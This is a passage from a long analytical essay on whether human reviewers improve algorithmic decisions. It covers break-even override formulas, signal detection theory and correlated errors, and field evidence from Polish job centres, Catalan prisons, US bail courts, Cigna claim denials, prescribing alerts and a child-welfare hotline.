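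Suppose the bank buys a better model that gets only 2% of its decisions wrong, and the careful officer works exactly as before. In 1,000 decisions, she now catches 8 of the 20 errors but wrongly changes about 10 of the 980 correct decisions, or 1%, so errors rise from 20 to about 22. Because there are now 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, the ratio she needs has risen from 9 to 49, while hers is still 40.

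Even if the officer's skill stays the same, review stops helping once e falls below f/(c + f), which for her is about 2.4%. Exception-only review can still help if the files she gets have an error rate above that threshold. If the bank picks out 100 uncertain files that contain 12 of the 20 errors, she fixes about 5 of those errors and spoils about 1 correct decision. That brings the total down to 16, and she reads a tenth of the files. This works only if the bank can tell which files are uncertain, and nobody reviews the 8 errors in the other files.

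Checking also takes time, which is harder to justify when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts written by AI. The prompt stated the error rate and counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. A person may not calculate this precisely, but an officer who has learned that the system is nearly always right has the same reason to stop checking.

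### When mistakes differ in cost

The break-even condition treats a missed error and a wrong override as equally bad. If they aren't, the bank multiplies the right-hand side by their relative cost:

c/f > (1 − e)/e × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error does twice as much harm as a wrong override, the hasty officer needs a ratio of only 4.5. Hers is 8, so her reviews are worth having even though they increase the number of errors. If a wrong override does five times as much harm as a missed error, the careful officer needs a ratio of 45 and falls short, even with the old model.

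Either mistake can end in a bad loan or an unfair refusal. A bank that cares which one happens should do the calculation twice, once for recommendations to approve and once for recommendations to decline, with separate values of e, c and f. It also has to decide whose losses to count, since refusing the plumber loses the bank some interest but may leave her without the van she works from.

The officer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule that review is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The careful officer prevents 31 errors per 1,000 files. If each file takes £5 of her time, reviewing 1,000 files costs £5,000, so review is worthwhile only if the average error would cost more than about £161. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold for sending items to a person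 suits every kind of item, because the losses, the cost of review and the reviewers' skill all vary.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The catch rate and the false-override rate tend to rise and fall together. An officer who overrides the system more readily will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements made from unclear evidence, distinguishes between how well she can tell correct decisions from wrong ones and how readily she overrides the system. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness.

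On this account, each file gives the officer some amount of evidence that the system is wrong. Wrong decisions produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two groups. Her response threshold is how much evidence she wants before she overrides. The usual measure of sensitivity is

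d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful officer has a d′ of about 2.1 and the hasty one about 1.4. The hasty officer therefore isn't just readier to override. She is worse at seeing which decisions are wrong.

Suppose the careful officer's manager tells her to raise her catch rate from 40% to 70%. If she lowers her threshold to do this and her sensitivity stays the same, her false-override rate rises to about 6%. With the original model, she leaves about 85 errors instead of 69. The best threshold for someone with her sensitivity leaves about 67, so her original threshold was already close to the best one.

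With the better model she should become more reluctant to override. If she waits for evidence so strong that she catches only 20% of the errors and wrongly changes fewer than 0.2% of the correct decisions, she brings the total down from 20 to about 18. So a person can still improve on a very good system, but by very little, and only if she almost always leaves it alone. (These figures assume that evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong decisions, which real cases may not.)

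Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well job candidates work with AI. This threshold rises as errors become rarer and falls as missed errors become more harmful. They describe over-reliance as a threshold that lets too much through for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as the opposite mistake.

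The distinction between sensitivity and threshold matters when a bank tries to improve its reviews. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Improving any of these should increase sensitivity, for example by showing officers all of an applicant's bank accounts. Requiring officers to write a report after each override changes their threshold without helping them see which decisions are wrong.

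An intervention can also raise accuracy without making anyone better at finding errors. Some participants in the used-car experiment saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, with explanations. The fuller display raised the share of correct final decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gain came from people overriding correct advice less often. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the display made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or not. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, a 2023 paper by Schoeffer and colleagues, had already explained why this can happen. If people can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, following them more blindly still raises expected accuracy.

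Two groups can also be equally accurate but make a different mix of mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation had a lower threshold, meaning they needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their threshold was no different. For a fraud investigator, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations at the same overall accuracy.

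### A filter in front of the reviewer

Suppose a filter misses 40% of the system's errors and an officer misses 60%. Multiplying the two rates to conclude that 24% of errors will get past both is valid only if their misses are independent, meaning that the officer is as good at finding the errors the filter missed as she is at finding errors in general.

Often she won't be. Suppose 60 of the original system's 100 errors are glaring, such as an income with an extra zero, and 40 are subtle. The careful officer catches 60% of the glaring errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so she catches her usual 40% overall. The filter catches 90% of the glaring errors and 15% of the subtle ones. Assume it corrects every error it catches and leaves correct decisions unchanged.

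| | Glaring | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors the filter misses | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Of those, errors the officer catches | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Errors that get past both | 2.4 | 30.6 | 33 |

So 33 errors get through, instead of the 24 that would if the officer still caught 40% of them. Her catch rate has dropped to 17.5% because the filter had already removed the errors she was good at catching. She still turns 9 correct decisions into errors, which brings the total to 42, compared with 40 for the filter alone. Her review now adds two errors, whereas it removed 31 when she worked alone, even though her skill and effort haven't changed.

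Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for AI models that write software and check it. Applied to the bank, it gives

share both miss = (filter's miss rate × officer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together across kinds of error. Here it is 9 percentage points, the difference between the observed 33% and the 24% that independence would predict. Ghanem also proposes dividing the observed figure by the predicted one. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the bank's is about 1.4.

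Engineers learned long ago not to assume that failures are independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Such failures coincide partly because programmers with similar training misread an unclear specification in the same way. A person and a filter have less in common than two programmers, but seeing the filter's result can make their errors more alike. An officer who sees "no problems found" before she opens the file has already partly accepted that result.

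The ratio can also fall below 1 if the officer is especially good at finding what the filter can't detect, such as the plumber's second account. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows what such review can add in a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments. When the simulated AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error at all. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with review of flagged cases alone and 25 with ordinary review added.

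### What an organisation has to record

Most organisations could easily count their overrides, but c and f also depend on which decisions were wrong, including those that nobody changed. For each case, the bank has to keep the system's original recommendation, what the filters did, the officer's decision and whether she saw the recommendation first. If her decision overwrites the system's recommendation in the database, the bank can't calculate c or f.

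Someone then has to establish the right answer, ideally without knowing what the system or the officer decided. The careful officer made 49 overrides, so an auditor can investigate all of them and find that 40 were right and 9 were wrong. The other 951 files are too many to investigate, so he checks a random 200 and finds 13 errors that she let through. Scaled up to all 951 files, that is about 62 missed errors, which puts her catch rate at 40 out of 102, or 39%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%. With the better model, a sample of 200 accepted files would turn up only two or three errors, far too few for a reliable estimate of any officer's catch rate.

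Planted errors help with this because the bank knows the right answer in advance and can include as many as it needs. They have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or they will measure how well the officer spots a different kind of error. If she reviews only what passes a filter, the bank should send the planted errors through the filter first and count only those that reach her.

Planted errors alone measure only c, so an officer could get a perfect score by overriding everything. Peh and colleagues therefore include true but surprising statements alongside the false ones, and mark people down for changing them. The bank could do the same with files that look odd but that the system got right. Small tests also need a correction, because an officer who catches 10 out of 10 has a catch rate of 100% and so an infinite d′. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to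 the number planted, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so for them the bank can check only whether the officer had the facts right. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the bank also has to choose one before it can count an unfair decision as an error.

Averages can mislead too. The officer's 40% catch rate was an average of 60% for glaring errors and 10% for subtle ones, and the bank would have needed the separate figures to see the problem with the filter. Ghanem recommends reporting results for each type of fault and measuring again whenever a model changes.

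## How often reviewers override, and what the rate shows

Much of the published evidence about real reviewers consists of override rates, because overrides are easier to count than errors. The rates range from under 1% in Polish job centres to more than 90% in some hospitals.

### Officials who rarely disagree

From 2014 to 2019, a program in Poland used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most of the data came from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to preset options. About two-thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. Around 30% were placed in the third, and job centres offered them little in practice.

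A clerk who changed someone's profile had to justify the change in the system. The unemployed person had no right to contest it. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) cites labour ministry data showing that staff accepted 99.4% of the program's profiles in the first six months, an override rate of 0.6%. Among the staff who did the profiling, 51.7% never changed a profile, and in 32% of offices nobody did.

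Chance helps explain the figure for individual staff. If every clerk had overridden at the average rate, someone who had profiled 100 people would still have had a 55% chance of never changing a profile. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the third of offices that made no changes, because an office that had profiled 1,000 people would have had only about a 0.2% chance of making none at that rate. Local practice is a more likely reason. AlgorithmWatch likewise found that the computer ultimately made the decision in many areas, while elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

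Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think staff probably made more changes in later years. In 2019 they surveyed one randomly chosen employee in each of 190 offices and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Only 18% always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did so half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. So 82% at least sometimes accepted a profile they believed was wrong. These answers are self-reported, but they show that failing to notice errors wasn't the only problem.

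Poland abolished the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the system could use. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on how rarely clerks changed the results.

Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi program since 2009 to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff rate the prisoner on up to 43 factors, and the full version of the program returns a low, medium or high risk. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people worked with the tool daily, including about 100 validators who checked the result.

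Jordi Camps, who ran the prison service's rehabilitation work, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' result matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021) reports in *RisCanvi*, an El País article, that Camps estimated staff changed the result in 1% of cases. The two figures are compatible, since the first means staff disagreed in at most 5% of cases. But Camps gave no period or number of cases for either, so they are weaker evidence than the Polish data.

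The override rates also cover only changes to the score, not what happens to the prisoner. A judge decides on parole, and a high score doesn't rule out release. Staff may respond to a high score by shortening a period of leave or adding an electronic tag. A validator can therefore accept nearly every score in a prison system that still releases many high-risk people.

The prison service changed RisCanvi's cut-offs in 2011 and added a score for general reoffending in 2017, according to Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that the Catalan justice department published. Dribia recommended a more modern model or, failing that, new cut-offs. In February 2025 the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). But Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive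 Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, still describe the older kind of statistical model as the one in use. Ara also reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Their reviewers had no current score to override, so no override rate would show this gap.

Spanish police use a third system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the program's risk level in about 95% of cases. Part of this agreement came from the rules, which let officers raise the level but not lower it. In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which dropped the lowest rating, previously given when the program detected no risk.

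Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. The low override rates fit this claim but don't establish it. Catalan staff supply the ratings that RisCanvi combines, so they start from the same information as the program. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, told Pascual that people given the 43 factors predict reoffending about as well as RisCanvi does. We should therefore expect some agreement even when staff have thought carefully about the case.

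### Judges and doctors who often disagree

A Kentucky law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail if judges had followed the recommendations. Only 29% were granted such release at the first bail decision. At first the law changed how judges set bail, but over time they drifted back towards their old habits.

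The judges' overrides also differed by the defendant's race, which a single statewide override rate would not show. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise Alex Albright's research on the same reform. Judges were more likely to override the default and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white, so their discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

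Judges elsewhere in the United States also disagree with risk tools far more often than Polish clerks did. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on such tools in criminal courts, including the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges in the trial who saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores people awaiting trial, followed it 70% of the time. Some of those judges' decisions would have matched the recommendation anyway, so the tool influenced fewer than 70% of the decisions.

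In Virginia, judges used sentencing scores less over time. They tended to be more lenient than the tool towards young defendants, but were more likely to give longer sentences than it recommended when the defendant was Black. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest that judges rely too much on these tools. But most of that evidence comes from the United States and covers only a few tools, so it doesn't contradict what happened in Polish job centres.

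Doctors in hospitals can also ignore a rule-based filter. When a doctor prescribes electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and against rules about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. If a rule matches, an alert appears, which the doctor can usually dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

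The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate varied even more, from 29% to 100%. A doctor may be right to dismiss an alert because she already knows about the interaction and has arranged blood tests to monitor it. She may also dismiss an important alert along with dozens of unimportant ones. The people who wrote the rules had good medical reasons for them, but this didn't ensure that anyone acted on the alerts.

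### Denials signed in batches

Review time is a separate sign of rubber-stamping, especially when reviewers agree with a system too quickly to have examined the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna, a US health insurer, used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials at once.

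According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 using PxDx, a rule-based filter. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctors' signatures made the filter's results look like medical decisions.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost claims and that the tool matched codes without using AI. It also said that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill when an insurer rejects a claim at that stage. Cigna's statements could all be true even if the doctors read nothing. If matching the codes was enough to decide a claim, it is unclear what the doctor's signature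 added.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, but did not decide whether the doctors had failed to review the patients' cases.

A doctor who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim may have studied a few and clicked through the rest, but could not have read most of the files. Short review times can therefore be evidence of rubber-stamping, though a reviewer who takes longer may still defer to the system because of automation bias.

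### Why some reviewers defer

Five explanations recur in discussions of override rates: heavy caseloads, having to give reasons only when disagreeing, fear of blame, weak authority and frequent false alarms. The evidence for them varies widely between the cases.

| Reviewers | How often they departed from the system | Causes with some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre staff | 0.6% of profiles in the first six months | Caseload, justifying only disagreement, fear of blame, weak authority |
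| Catalan prison staff | 1%, or at most 5%, by an official's estimates in the early 2020s | None measured |
| Spanish police using VioGén | About 5%, reported in 2022 | Weak authority, since officers could only raise the level |
| Kentucky judges | 29% of defendants got release without money bail, against about 90% under the recommendations | Old habits, which encouraged departures |
| Judges in the randomised trial | 30% of recommendations | None of the five |
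| Doctors receiving drug alerts | 46% to 96% of alerts, in studies up to 2020 | Frequent false alarms, which encouraged departures |

The fullest evidence comes from Poland. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider profiles in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software's design made this worse, because clerks who changed a profile left a written justification that a supervisor could criticise, but could blame the computer if they accepted a wrong one. The EDPS found that some local managers also discouraged or banned changes.

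Low override rates were partly what the Polish ministry wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues quote its argument that job-centre staff would make subjective errors if they chose who got help without a mathematical tool. The ministry said staff had the final say, but it also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions, and every override worked against that. In Catalonia, Camps wanted a consistent score for a similar reason. He told Pascual that sex offenders often behave very well in prison, which can mislead staff about the risk they pose, and that other staff may be harsher on Roma prisoners or drug users.

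*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people rely on machines too much. It adds the influence of policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. The 2019 survey supports this broader account. An employee who thinks that a profile is wrong and still leaves it in place needs time to correct errors and a manager who will support her when she does, rather than training to spot them.

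Some reviewers still override recommendations when they have to justify doing so. Lee and colleagues describe a study of workers who screened calls to a US child-welfare hotline. The workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score's recommendation, but they still did so, and more often when the score they saw was wrong. The effort of overriding may therefore matter less where supervisors take disagreement seriously, although the study wasn't designed to test that.

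Judges have more authority to override than job-centre clerks do. A judge doesn't need a manager's permission to set a different bail condition, and her profession expects her to decide for herself. But judges also have different training and often hear from the defendant's lawyer, so the gap between their 30% override rate and the clerks' 0.6% doesn't measure the effect of authority alone.

Nobody has shown why Catalan prison staff agree with RisCanvi so often. Prison boards in Catalonia made about 45,000 decisions on prisoners' classification and leave in 2023, so workload is a plausible reason. Gemma Galdón, the head of Eticas, told Pascual that if an organisation lets each employee decide how to use a score, some people will trust the software and simply validate its decision. In the same article, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert in the ethics of algorithms, said that people hide behind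 an algorithm when it suits them and reject its suggestions when these clash with their prejudices. Reviewers who behave like this could have a low or a high override rate, depending on how often the algorithm's suggestions match their prejudices.

False alarms raise the override rate because doctors may stop reading the alerts carefully, like the nurse in Brandwine's comparison. This is also a failure of attention, although it looks like the opposite of deference. A Polish clerk who accepts everything and a doctor who dismisses everything may both be responding to a system that rarely gives them a good reason to stop and think.

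### What a rate can establish

An override rate puts a limit on how many errors reviewers could have corrected. Suppose they override a share r of all outputs, and a share e of the outputs are wrong. Even if every override fixes an error, they can't catch more than r out of e:

catch rate ≤ r/e

Singh and Castillo tested the RisCanvi model on 1,881 releases from Catalan prisons in 2019 and checked who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The model was wrong about 28.5% of them, mostly because it missed 84% of the people who reoffended. Even if every change was right, staff would have corrected at most 18% of the errors by changing 5% of the scores, and under 4% by changing 1%.

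This calculation combines an official's estimates for the whole prison system with the model's results for one group of releases, so it is only a rough guide. It also counts a score as wrong if the prediction didn't come true, though no reviewer could have foreseen every later crime. The share of errors also depends on the cut-off. Dribia counted only a high rating as a warning and found that the full version missed 81% of people who reoffended. An official study from 2014 counted medium ratings too and found that the tool had warned about 77% of those who reoffended, but more than four in five of its warnings were false. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, so the older figures may not describe the present tool.

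There is no agreed measure of how many profiles in Poland were wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions, so an error rate near zero is hard to believe. If one profile in ten was wrong, an override rate of 0.6% means that staff corrected at most 6% of the errors. The same override rate means that they made at most 0.6% of profiles worse, so reviewers with a very low override rate have little effect, good or bad.

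A high override rate can show the opposite failure, in which reviewers reverse correct outputs. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and its reviewers override it in 30%, at least a third of their overrides must reverse a correct output. Both calculations require the tool's error rate, and even with it, the same override rate can come from a careful reviewer or from someone who overrides the tool at random.

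Override rates also don't count changes that people make before a score appears. Polish clerks who asked unemployed people what was stopping them from returning to work had to choose one of 22 preset answers. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff might sometimes adjust decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk who chose a different answer could get a different profile without recording an override. RisCanvi also depends on ratings that staff enter, and some of these, such as a prisoner's impulsivity, require judgement.

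It is hard to tell from a low override rate whether reviewers followed the system or reached the same conclusion independently. Lee and colleagues separated the two possibilities in an experiment at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Because the choice was random, any difference in admission rates between applications shown with the higher score and those shown with the lower score would have come from the score itself.

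The study found little evidence of a difference, even when the models disagreed substantially. The models were trained on the university's past decisions, so officers who ignored the score would still have agreed with it often. A high admission rate among high-scoring applicants therefore doesn't show that officers were following the score.

The result may not apply to clerks or prison staff, because the university told its officers to treat the score as a rough signal and didn't ask them to accept or reject a recommendation. But an employer with two equally accurate models could run the same test on its own reviewers. If their decisions depended on which model's score they saw, the employer would know that some of their agreement was deference.

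## Whether overrides correct errors in the field

Showing reviewers one of two scores at random, as the university did, can reveal whether they follow the score, but not whether they are right when they depart from it. That requires knowing how each case would have turned out, which an override often makes impossible. Suppose a risk score recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him instead. The detention was unnecessary if he would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. But a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so needless and necessary detentions look the same in the records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses.

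Whether overrides appear to correct errors can depend on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who were free to override a score. None of the judges did worse than the score if everyone they detained would have missed court or been arrested again, but 98% did worse if nobody they detained would have.

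### How random assignment helps

Many courts assign cases by rota, so judges who cover similar shifts get similar groups of defendants, much as if cases were assigned at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict colleague would have detained. How those people behave after release shows how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved, on average, if released.

Angelova and colleagues took all the defendants whose scores fell below a given cut-off. For each judge, they calculated what share of this group she had released and how many of those released then committed misconduct. Some judges had released nearly all of the group, so the researchers could extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone in it. This gave them an estimate of what would have happened if the court had followed the score. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs and compared each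 judge with the score at her own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores, so the comparison did not count leniency for or against her.

In the other method, a court randomly chooses whether to show the judge the tool's score in each case. The cases with and without the score should include about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, she must have needlessly detained more of them there. Researchers can therefore compare the number of mistakes in the two groups without learning which detained defendants were harmless.

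Such a trial tests whether the score improves the judge's decisions. It is harder to test whether her overrides improve on the score, because courts don't run a third group in which the score alone decides. A trial on its own usually gives only a range of possible answers to that second question.

### Bail judges who did worse than the score

The mid-Atlantic study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score at the same release rate, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 78%. They estimate that about 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1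 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised by 2.4 points the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

Of the people the judges released, 15.9% got into trouble in one of these ways. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. So the people the judges detained seem to have been no riskier, on average, than the people they released.

The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and experience, sex and political party didn't predict who they were, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

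Both groups used the information behind the score, such as past arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the score left out. Each judge had a report with details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns the court's pretrial officer had noted. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which did much to predict trouble, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also set money bail less often and attached drug or alcohol conditions more often.

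The weaker judges reacted to news that had nothing to do with the case in front of them. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts (standard error 2.2). The better judges' rates hardly moved. This evidence on what separates the two groups is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted the judges using noisy estimates for each judge.

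Most of the judges' extra information was of little use, such as whether the defendant had a telephone. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who spent longer with each defendant might learn something more useful.

The law in this city allowed the judges only one aim, which was to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. This weakens the defence that they were pursuing aims the score ignored. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score.

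Public pressure changed how often judges followed the score but didn't improve their choices about when to follow it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. Like the Polish clerks, judges who follow a score have some protection from blame if things go wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* similarly suggests that a recommendation works partly by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge.

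### When the judge wants something else

Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may properly consider more than the risk of another crime. Virginia gives judges a risk score in some felony cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the score's effects partly by comparing defendants on either side of a cut-off. Judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

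They also simulated what would have happened if the judges had always followed the recommendations. According to the summary in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. Being young raises the risk score, but many judges seem to treat it as a reason for mercy, since they are lenient towards young defendants. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than recommended may agree with the score's prediction, so it would be wrong to count her override as a failed attempt to correct an error.

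### One score in Wisconsin and Utah

The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which had the 30% override rate, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the trial's interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and about 75% when it was shown, a rise of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% for cases where judges saw the recommendation, but that is closer to the trial's figure for cases where they didn't. Seeing the recommendation made no detectable difference to how often the bail decision was wrong.

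The judge compares well with the tool alone. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people, with no clear sign that it would also have imposed it on more of those who went on to miss court or offend. The comparison depends on how bad each mistake is considered to be. The judge does better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For new violent crime, she does better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad. The tool alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

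This result can be consistent with the mid-Atlantic one because the two studies hold different things constant. The Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool, and part of her advantage comes from imposing bail less often. Angelova and colleagues removed any such advantage by comparing each judge with the score at the same release rate. A judge can be better than the tool at deciding how many people to release but worse at choosing which ones. The Dane County result also rests on a single judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

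In Utah, by contrast, judges were often stricter than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of the same tool in four counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files, without hearing from anyone. When they saw a recommendation to release someone without bail, they imposed cash bail anyway about 72% of the time. Within two years, 14.8% of the defendants given cash bail against the recommendation were arrested again, compared with 11.8% of those released as the tool advised.

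The small gap doesn't show that much of this bail was needless, because bail may have stopped some of those people from offending and made others more likely to offend, for instance if they lost a job while in jail. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen without an intervention. If a defendant is high-risk whether or not he has to pay bail, an accurate prediction is a poor reason to impose it. A judge who overrides the score because bail won't help can be right even if the defendant later commits a crime.

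### Child protection staff who had heard the call

Staff at a US child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode a risk score more often when it was wrong. The county introduced the score in August 2016. It runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. The county later discovered that some of the software's queries of family records wrongly returned zero, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. This accident is valuable because it would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores for real children on purpose.

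*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using data up to December 2017. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% when it was not. Staff seem to have been right to send more of the calls whose scores were too low, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families investigated after those calls, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

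Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a flag, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those that the fault had flagged by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong flags and about a third of the right ones. Rejecting a right flag wasn't always a mistake, since the call may have described nothing that counts as abuse, or someone may have visited the family the month before. It would therefore be too harsh to count every such rejection as an error and conclude that the review would reduce errors only when more than four in ten flags were wrong.

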